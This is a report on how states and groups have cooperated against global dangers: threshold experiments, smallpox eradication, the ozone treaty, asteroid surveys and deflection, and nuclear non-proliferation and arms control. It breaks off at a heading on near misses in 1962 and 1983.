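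Nielsen notes that whether a recipe is ruinous depends partly on what else people have already developed. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune. If one country develops a good vaccine and shares it, there is less need for universal restraint. Some recipes may have no defence, and the only protection would be to avoid the research that leads to them. Nielsen expects superintelligence to hasten the discovery of such recipes. If it were not approaching, he would probably leave the problem to later generations, because people have so far dealt surprisingly well with the dangers that science creates. His view is almost the reverse of the argument that only a superintelligence can keep humanity safe.

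### Experiments with a common target

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested whether people will pay to avert a shared loss. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, an average of €20 each, the students kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of it with a probability they knew from the start.

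Of the ten groups at each level of risk, five reached the target when the probability of loss was 90 percent, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent. Missing the target was reasonable at 10 percent, because a player in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 on average, while a player who paid a fair share in a successful group kept €20. The expected amount for a group that paid nothing fell to €20 per player at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. It is more surprising that five groups failed at 90 percent, when the target was clearly worth reaching. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 for existential risk over a century is closer to 10 percent than to 90 percent, but preventing real catastrophes should cost far less than half of what people own.

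Unlike Milinski's players, the 400 students in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) could negotiate. In groups of ten, they could propose a group target and pledge their own contributions, then played one round in which they bought poker chips representing emissions cuts. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each, and every chip earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost about €15.

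Students in 20 of the groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Eighteen of these groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player contributed much less than promised. It made no difference whether the loss was exactly €15 or a random amount between €10 and €20. Students in the other 20 groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Sixteen of these groups bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced at least an 80 percent chance of it. The 20 groups that didn't know the threshold bought fewer than 80 chips on average, about half as many as the groups that did.

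Uncertainty had this effect because players no longer knew whether their own chips would prevent the loss. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips and nine players had each bought 15, the tenth player could save €15 by buying the last 15. When the threshold was uncertain, one more chip reduced the chance of the loss by at most one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to each player. Including the ordinary return of €0.05, a €1 chip was worth at most €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the group. The students seem to have understood this. Those who did not know the threshold proposed higher targets than those who did, but most of them then contributed less than they had pledged.

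*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, by Barrett and Dannenberg, later found that people can tolerate very little uncertainty about the threshold for avoiding a loss. Four groups in ten avoided the loss when the threshold lay between 145 and 155 chips, and none did when it lay between 140 and 160. Another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, found that people did especially badly when they did not know how likely each possible threshold was. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

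Better information can help even after the game has started. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six again played ten rounds, with a threshold that was either exactly $120 or anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of the groups with the uncertain threshold unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range.

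| What the groups knew | Groups out of ten that collected at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Threshold of exactly $120 | 9 |
| $0 to $240, no warning | 3 |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 4 |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 7 |

With so few groups, the difference between the precise warning and no warning could still be due to chance. Only two of the groups that received the precise warning collected the $132 needed to be completely safe, which required just $22 from each player.

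Most existential risks resemble the games with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how many nuclear explosions civilisation could survive, or how capable an AI must be before people lose control of it. States can agree on a clear line, such as a ban on all nuclear tests, so that everyone can see who has crossed it. But they have less reason to respect a negotiated line than a known natural threshold, since crossing the negotiated line slightly may cause no harm.

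### From students to states

Students who fail in such a game lose only a little money. The experiments can show which features of a problem make cooperation easier, but not how often governments will succeed.

Governments have several advantages that the students in the one-round games lacked. They deal with one another for decades and can punish a broken promise later. They can also link separate issues. *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, an essay on the theory of international relations, gives the example of a state that threatens higher tariffs if its rival breaks an arms agreement. The essay adds that institutions provide ways to punish cheating.

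Cooperation is also harder for governments than for the players in these games, who had equal resources, agreed on the danger, and paid with their own money for their own benefit. Governments answer to voters or to a ruling elite. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, made the game somewhat more like diplomacy by dividing 18 players into six "countries" of three. The most profitable strategy was to give less than a fair share and leave more cooperative players to make up the difference. This rewards countries for stubbornness, though it does not necessarily cause a disaster.

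Delay also weakens cooperation. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes an experiment in which players cooperated less when the reward was some weeks away, and less still when it would benefit future generations instead of themselves. Much of the benefit of preventing extinction would go to people not yet born. Advocates may therefore get further with governments by stressing the danger to people alive today, which on Jones's figures is reason enough to act.

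### Many centres of authority

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation water. These differ from pure public goods because a fish that one person catches is gone and users can sometimes keep outsiders away. But the temptation is similar, since each user gains by taking more than a fair share. Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that players in laboratory games took less from a shared resource when they could talk to each other, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

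The arrangements that lasted tended to share several features, which Ostrom set out in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Users knew who had rights to the resource, and they helped make the rules. Users, or people accountable to them, watched for cheating, and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. Users also had cheap ways to settle disputes.

Ostrom's *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009) applies these lessons to a global problem. A polycentric system has many centres of authority, such as cities, regions, states and international bodies, with overlapping responsibilities. Ostrom doubts that a policy adopted only at the global level would win enough trust from citizens and companies. Smaller units can try different methods, compare the results and monitor one another. People are also more willing to make an effort when they can see others doing so.

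Ostrom's approach suits dangers that many small efforts can reduce. For example, a city that monitors its waste water for new pathogens gives itself and everyone else earlier warning. The approach is much less suited to dangers where a single violation could be catastrophic. A village can respond to a first theft of water with a small fine, but a fine is useless after someone has released a pathogen that kills most of humanity. The people she studied could also usually see their neighbours' fields and boats, whereas a laboratory can hide its work. Local authorities could still help by inspecting laboratories and reporting small breaches, provided that a common rule covers the places where nobody inspects.

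### When one optimist decides for everyone

Another problem arises when many decision-makers can each act alone, because the most optimistic one effectively decides for everyone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this the "unilateralist's curse", and it can occur even if all of them want the best for humanity. Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a virus far deadlier, and each must decide whether to publish. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory, despite careful thought, has a 5 percent chance of misjudging this. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 laboratories it is about 92 percent.

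Taxes and trade sanctions are not an obvious solution, because the laboratory that publishes believes it is doing good. The paper suggests that people in such a position should give weight to others' decisions not to act. They could share their reasons, vote or leave the decision to a body they all accept. If the ten laboratories agreed to publish only when at least six were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3 in a million. Real scientists read the same papers and share the same blind spots, so their errors are not independent and a vote would protect them less than this figure implies.

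The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If every participant has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides, and the group may reject a useful vaccine or a good treaty. Requiring everyone's consent is therefore a reasonable rule for irreversible actions but a poor one for routine precautions.

### Pooling what people know

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that researchers rely too much on games such as the prisoners' dilemma. They think acting together also requires combining knowledge that many people hold separately. A group whose members all want the same thing can still fail if nobody assembles the evidence, or if everyone copies a confident speaker.

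Yang and Sandberg review research on what makes groups perform well. Groups that do well on one kind of task, such as brainstorming or moral reasoning, tend to do well on others, and a single factor accounts for 43 percent of the variation in performance. How members treat one another seems to matter more than how clever each member is, and groups do better when members speak for roughly equal amounts of time. Variety in what members know also helps, while copying often hurts. A committed minority can change what everyone else does. In one set of experiments, about 25 percent of participants were enough to overturn a social convention. They credit such minorities with drawing attention to lead pollution and damage to the ozone layer.

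To foresee dangers, Yang and Sandberg recommend prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, which combine many people's estimates. In one experiment, a market predicted rates of epidemic disease better than past trends did. It is less clear how much these methods can help with extinction, since nobody can score the forecasts afterwards, and specialists and superforecasters still disagreed at the end of the 2022 tournament. Much of the other evidence comes from small groups working on set tasks, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that it does not yet show how to build a good institution.

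Better information would still help with several of the problems above. A precise warning seems to make people contribute more, and laboratories that compare their judgements are less likely to publish something disastrous. But people have reasons to hide what they know. When SARS broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. Barrett notes that they had no legal duty to report it, because the international health regulations then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

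## Which global dangers have people already reduced together?

Governments have worked together to eradicate smallpox, stop nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and find most of the asteroids big enough to threaten civilisation. Even governments that hid outbreaks in some years worked openly with their rivals in others. None of these dangers was likely to end humanity within a century, so these cases are better evidence about how cooperation works than about whether it can prevent extinction.

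### Smallpox

Smallpox killed about 30 percent of people who caught its severe form, and it killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization's members eradicate it, and they agreed the next year. But they gave the programme little money, and in 1967 the virus still infected 10 to 15 million people and killed about 2 million.

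By then the members had approved a stronger programme with a special budget of $2.4 million a year. It passed with only two votes more than it needed. The American epidemiologist Donald Henderson ran the programme from Geneva. The Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survived tropical heat. The United States provided money and staff and led the campaign in West and Central Africa. A new two-pronged needle used about a quarter of the usual amount of vaccine, and volunteers could learn to use it in minutes.

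The United States and the Soviet Union did not have to trust each other much to work together against smallpox. Laboratories could test the donated vaccine, and inspectors could check a district's reports by looking for vaccination scars and for the marks smallpox left on its victims' faces. Neither country gave up any military advantage by helping.

The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population everywhere. If each patient would infect five others in an unprotected population, an outbreak shrinks once more than 80 percent of people are immune, because each patient then infects fewer than one other person on average. But in crowded regions, the disease persisted even above 80 percent vaccination. Vaccinators kept missing the same hard-to-reach people.

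In December 1966 the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine in eastern Nigeria and tried another method. He asked missionaries to report cases by radio and vaccinated people around each outbreak instead of the whole population. The disease disappeared from the region within months, although fewer than half of the people there had had the vaccine. The method, known as surveillance and containment or ring vaccination, became the programme's main strategy:

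1. Searchers went to markets, schools and homes with a picture of a patient and asked whether anyone had seen the disease. Later they offered rewards for reports.
2. A team isolated each patient, often at home with a guard at the door.
3. The team vaccinated the household and everyone else the patient had met, and then the people around those contacts.
4. It watched the contacts for fever and started again around any new case.

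This worked because the virus had several weaknesses. Patients spread it mainly after they had a rash, so the searchers could see who was infectious. The vaccine usually prevented illness, or at least made it milder, even when given a few days after exposure. About two weeks passed between one case and the next, which gave the teams time to catch up. The virus also had no animal host from which it could return.

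India needed more than 100,000 people to search for smallpox cases and had its last home-grown case in May 1975. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A year later the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer. The World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

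In the official history *Smallpox and its Eradication* (1988), Frank Fenner and colleagues estimated that eradicating smallpox cost about $300 million from 1967, of which foreign donors paid $98 million. Rich countries had been spending about $350 million a year on vaccination and border checks, so they recovered the donations within four months of ending those measures. Eradication is a weakest-link good. Rich countries could stop paying for their own defences only when the last country had eliminated the disease, so they gained by paying for vaccination in poor ones.

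At the 1967 rate, smallpox would have killed nearly 100 million more people between 1978 and 2026. The toll would probably have been lower, because many countries would have eliminated the disease through ordinary vaccination, as Europe, North America and China already had. Smallpox was never likely to cause human extinction. The world's population kept growing through many centuries of the disease, although smallpox and other diseases from Europe devastated the peoples of the Americas, who had no immunity. Eradication also brought back some of that vulnerability, because most people born since the 1970s have never been vaccinated, and the Soviet Union was secretly making the virus into a weapon while it donated vaccine.

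### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They were stable enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists warned of this in the early 1970s. Governments began negotiating in 1981 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, which committed them to research but not to cuts (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

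The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987. At first it required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and it let developing countries increase theirs for a time. Its designers included two rules to deter free-riding. The treaty would take effect only once at least eleven states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked making cuts while the largest users stayed out. Members also had to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, as in the coordination game that Barrett and Dannenberg describe.

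Trade restrictions alone would have been a poor way to bring China and India, which had large populations and very few refrigerators, into the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying with the treaty. The fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

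The members then tightened the treaty repeatedly:

| Year and place | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1990, London | Ten more CFCs and two other chemicals; the Multilateral Fund |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Controls on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) and methyl bromide; a procedure for countries that fail to comply |
| 1997, Montreal | Licences for imports and exports; a ban on trade in methyl bromide with countries outside the Copenhagen amendment |
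| 1999, Beijing | Controls on one more chemical and further limits on HCFCs |
| 2016, Kigali | Gradual cuts in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |

Countries have to ratify amendments that add new chemicals, but faster cuts in chemicals already on the list take effect automatically, so a reluctant parliament cannot delay them. This let governments start with a modest treaty and strengthen it as the science and the substitutes improved.

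Industry first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and later with HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the Kigali Amendment's cuts to HFCs will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all members met their first targets, and world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

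The economic case for cooperating on the Montreal Protocol was unusually strong. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring about $3.6 trillion in benefits, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. If the United States had made the cuts alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These estimates depend heavily on the value given to lives far in the future, but even a tenth of the lower benefit estimate is several times the cost. The industry was also small. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and it came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to sell substitutes and preferred rules that also bound its competitors.

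Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. The official 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stayed the same, the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Scientists publish such an assessment every four years, and the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

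A single year's ozone hole is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit about 27 percent below the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes its size to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air, and notes that ozone concentrations stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

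Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates suggest. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock for other products, because negotiators assumed only about 0.5 percent would leak. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

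Monitoring has been essential to enforcement. In 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had risen since about 2012. Measurements in Korea and Japan later showed that much of the increase came from eastern China, and the emissions fell sharply after the authorities there acted. Monitoring has not yet explained a discrepancy in emissions of HFC-23, a by-product of chemical manufacturing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that estimates based on countries' data differ from those based on atmospheric measurements by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. The monitoring network is also shrinking, and WMO warns in Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) that scientists are losing the ability to track long-term recovery. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, members could not agree on arrangements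 for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to give its Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, down from a record of almost $1 billion in the previous budget. Only $360 million of this is new money. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel had estimated developing countries would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the fund will have between 41 and 57 percent of that. The shortfall may matter less than it seems, since the other $335 million is money the fund had not managed to spend. Even so, after nearly forty years of success under the treaty, the parties still have to negotiate the fund's budget every three years.

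In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA modelled a world without the Montreal Protocol. They assumed that production of ozone-depleting chemicals would keep growing by 3 percent a year, and found that two-thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065. That would have caused widespread cancer and damaged crops, though it probably would not have killed everyone. They also assumed that people would watch the damage for decades without reacting. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty, and other countries would surely have followed as the harm grew. Cooperation made the cuts much faster and more complete. It also slowed climate change. The International Institute for Sustainable Development cites an estimate that the treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

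Luck also helped the ozone treaty succeed, because the chemicals in use gave people time to negotiate it. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on ozone, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry might have developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than the chlorine in CFCs, so the world could have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before scientists understood the cause.

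### Asteroids

An asteroid about 10 kilometres wide struck Mexico 66 million years ago and wiped out most species, including all dinosaurs except birds. Asteroid impacts are the only one of the three dangers that could clearly end humanity, but large impacts are very rare. The table gives rounded estimates for asteroids whose orbits bring them near Earth, and the share that astronomers had found by the end of 2025.

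| Minimum diameter | Estimated number | Share found | Typical time between impacts | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | About 4 | Nearly all | More than 100 million years | Mass extinction |
| 1 km | About 900 | More than 95% | More than 500,000 years | Global |
| 140 m | About 25,000 | About 45% | About 20,000 years | A region or small country |
| 50 m | More than 200,000 | Less than 10% | About 1,000 years | A city |

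The search for near-Earth asteroids became systematic in 1998, when NASA set a goal of finding 90 percent of those wider than 1 kilometre within ten years. It met that goal about two years late. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, and NASA missed that deadline by a wide margin. Its next survey telescope, NEO Surveyor, is planned to launch no earlier than 2027 and will look for the heat of dark asteroids that ordinary telescopes miss.

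Survey telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times a night, and software looks for dots that have moved. Observers around the world send their measurements to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) then calculate the orbits separately and compare their results.

Ord calculates that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide hits Earth in about one of every 6,000 centuries. After the surveys, he puts the chance for the next hundred years at 1 in 120,000. The estimate fell twentyfold only because none of the large asteroids the surveys found is on course to hit Earth soon. If one had been, finding it would only have given people time to deflect it, and nobody had tested a way of doing that until 2022.

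On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. The spacecraft weighed about 570 kilograms and was travelling at 6 kilometres a second. The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success. The crash threw rock backwards, which pushed the asteroid forwards, so its momentum changed by roughly 3.6 times as much as it would have from the spacecraft's momentum alone. The mission cost about $325 million. ESA launched a second spacecraft, Hera, in 2024 to examine the damage and measure the asteroid's mass.

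The speed of Dimorphos changed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. The same change in speed would move a lone asteroid about 2,600 kilometres along its orbit in ten years, because it would also change how long each trip around the sun takes. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would need that push about 25 years in advance, or several such pushes later. Early detection is therefore at least as important as the spacecraft.

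The warning system had its first serious use soon afterwards. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after it passed Earth. By late January, NASA and ESA gave it more than a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032, so the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issued a formal notice. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February 2025, the highest ever for an object of that size or larger, and fell to 0.004 percent within a week.

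When an asteroid is going to miss, the estimated probability of impact normally rises before it drops sharply. Astronomers start with a long strip of places where the asteroid could be on the date in question. As new observations shorten the strip, Earth takes up a larger share of it and the probability rises. Once the strip no longer includes Earth, the probability drops. The James Webb Space Telescope later showed that 2024 YR4 is about 60 metres wide, enough to destroy a city but not a civilisation. In mid-2025 astronomers still gave it about a 4 percent chance of hitting the Moon.

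The network and a second body, in which space agencies plan possible deflection missions, grew out of recommendations that the UN General Assembly welcomed in December 2013. That February, an undetected asteroid about 20 metres wide had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people. Both bodies can share information and give advice, but neither can order a country to launch a mission or decide who pays for it. The 2025 alert tested the warning system, but not how countries would make those decisions.

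Most of the work of surveying asteroids needed little cooperation, which makes it a clear case of a single best effort. American-funded telescopes have made the great majority of discoveries. Humanity would almost certainly have survived the past thirty years without the surveys, but it would not have known that it was safe from nearly all the largest asteroids.

### Could someone aim an asteroid at Earth?

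In *Dangers of asteroid deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Large natural impacts are so rare that even a small chance of an accident, or of misuse by a reckless leader, could outweigh the protection. They supported the surveys but thought people should not develop deflection technology until they needed it.

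The surveys have since strengthened their argument in one respect. On Ord's figures, a permanent system for deflecting large asteroids would do more harm than good unless its chance of causing an impact were below 1 in 120,000 per century. Ord thinks such an impact is extremely unlikely but may still be a larger risk than a natural one.

One reply is that steering an asteroid into Earth is much harder than deflecting it, because an attacker has to bring it to a particular point at a particular time, while a defender can push it either way as long as it misses. An attacker with a spacecraft like DART and ten years to wait could only use an asteroid that was already going to pass within a few thousand kilometres of Earth. An asteroid 1 kilometre wide is also about 300 times as heavy as Dimorphos, so the same crash would move it only about 9 kilometres in ten years. DART is therefore useless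 both as a doomsday weapon and as a defence against an asteroid of that size. The objection applies most to nuclear explosives, which could deflect larger asteroids.

Others reply that no government would choose such a weapon. It would take years to arrive, other countries' telescopes could see the orbit change, and a state able to attempt it could already use nuclear missiles, which arrive within half an hour. This reply is more convincing about war than about someone who wants to kill everyone, including their own people, but that person would need to control a space programme for years without anyone intervening.

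A less dramatic misuse is more plausible. A mission that pushes an asteroid only part of the way off its course would move the point of impact across the Earth's surface, perhaps from one country to another. The former astronaut Russell Schweickart called this the real deflection dilemma, and it is a good reason to agree on rules before an emergency. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait is still sensible for nuclear deflection of large asteroids, because astronomers would probably have decades of warning. It is less suitable for objects like 2024 YR4, which might give only a few years' warning, and for comets from the outer solar system.

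### Why these dangers were easier

In each case, a few companies or governments could do most of what was needed. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, one country paid for most of the asteroid surveys, and two superpowers supplied much of what the smallpox programme needed. The remedies were cheap, or soon became so. People could also check the results by looking for new cases, measuring the atmosphere or tracking an asteroid's orbit, so cheating was hard to hide for long and donors could see what their money had achieved.

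Just as important, hardly anyone powerful wanted the danger to continue. Nobody profits from an asteroid, and CFC makers could sell something else. Fossil fuels fit this pattern much less well. Alberto Troccoli, quoted in NE Global's *UN says ozone layer recovery is on track*, considers it extremely challenging to extend the ozone approach to broad climate agreements, because they cover many sectors at once. He suggests dividing them into narrower, more manageable problems. That might also work for some existential risks. For instance, governments could control the machines that make DNA without first agreeing on the rest of biotechnology.

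People could also fail at first and still have time to notice and do better. The smallpox programme achieved little in its early years, the first version of the Montreal Protocol was too weak to save the ozone layer, and NASA is years behind in its search for smaller asteroids. A first failure with an engineered pandemic or an unaligned superintelligence might leave no chance to try again.

These cases are famous because they succeeded, so cooperation probably fails more often than they suggest. The World Health Organization began a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, with many of the same members and far more money than it first gave to smallpox, and abandoned the goal in 1969. Mosquitoes had become resistant to the insecticide and parasites to the drugs, and many infected people had no visible symptoms. Malaria still kills about 600,000 people a year. Nuclear weapons and advanced AI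 are harder to give up because governments and companies want them for the power they give, and no one can offer a cheap substitute for that power.

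## How well have institutions contained nuclear weapons and engineered disease?

Some governments want nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, which makes these a harder test of institutions than smallpox or asteroids. Governments have still made agreements about both. How much these agreements have achieved depends on whether states kept them, which outsiders have often been unable to check.

### The spread of nuclear weapons

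In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. In 2026, nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Nine countries make 36 pairs that could fight a nuclear war with each other, and 25 would make 300, although most pairs would have no quarrel.

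The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has about 190 members. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had all exploded a device before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they may use nuclear power for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving, which any member may do on three months' notice.

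The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states are keeping their promise not to build weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors weigh it, take samples and watch it with cameras between visits. They try to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either is roughly enough for a bomb. Nobody checks the five states' promise to negotiate, and the treaty sets no date or number to check it against.

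Audits of declared material cannot detect material that a state never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In response, the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced the Additional Protocol in 1997, a voluntary addition to its agreements that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice and swab surfaces for traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 states have accepted it.

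Governments do not always resolve a nuclear danger after inspectors detect it. In 1992 inspectors' samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Years of sanctions and negotiations followed, but the country tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also tracked Iran's uranium, and by June 2025 the country had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment sites, Iran restricted inspections, and the International Atomic Energy Agency could no longer verify where the material was.

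The treaty also has clearer successes. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. Inspectors then checked its records and materials. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

It is hard to know how many other states would have built bombs without the treaty. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan all explored the possibility and stopped. Cost and American protection probably explain much of this, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard to stop. But some governments may want a bomb only if a neighbour is getting one. When two neighbours both feel this way, they face a coordination problem rather than a prisoners' dilemma, and inspections help to solve it by reassuring each that the other is holding back. The treaty probably deserves a good part of the credit for restraint in states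 like these, but it probably does little to restrain a government as determined as North Korea's.

### Fewer warheads, then no limits

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986. It has about 12,000 now, and the United States and Russia hold nearly 90 percent of them. Four agreements between Washington and Moscow show how limits on these weapons and checks on compliance developed.

| Agreement | What they agreed | How they checked | What changed |
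|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | A freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | Warhead numbers kept rising, because one missile could carry several |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and inspectors | They destroyed 2,692 missiles; the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of cheating |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads each, under the treaty's counting rules | Inspectors and exchanges of data | Both met the limit by 2001 |
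| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, under new counting rules | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side and exchanges of data | Both met the limit by 2018; the treaty expired in 2026 |

The treaties caused only part of the decline. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or any inspections. Better relations made both the treaties and the unilateral cuts possible. The treaties gave each side evidence of what the other was doing, so each was less tempted to prepare for the worst.

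Verification under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, broke down years before the treaty's limits ended. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and stopped exchanging data, but said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, ending the limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two countries talked.

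When the six months were over, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was no dialogue. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that at the end of September the two countries had no nuclear arms treaty left in force and had not begun negotiating a replacement.

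On 19 November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev said the same 41 years earlier. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no talks on arms limits. China has consistently refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. It has perhaps 600 warheads, roughly twice as many as in 2020. Putin said after the meeting that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

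The United States and Russia both have spare warheads that they could load onto existing missiles, so either could exceed the old limits without building anything new. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that only a very large nuclear exchange could threaten humanity's survival, and that only a war between great powers is likely to cause one. If so, the cuts since 1986 have probably reduced the danger of extinction more than the danger of war. Now that the limits are gone, a new arms race could raise the danger of extinction again, even if it made war no more likely.

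### Near misses in 1962 and 1983

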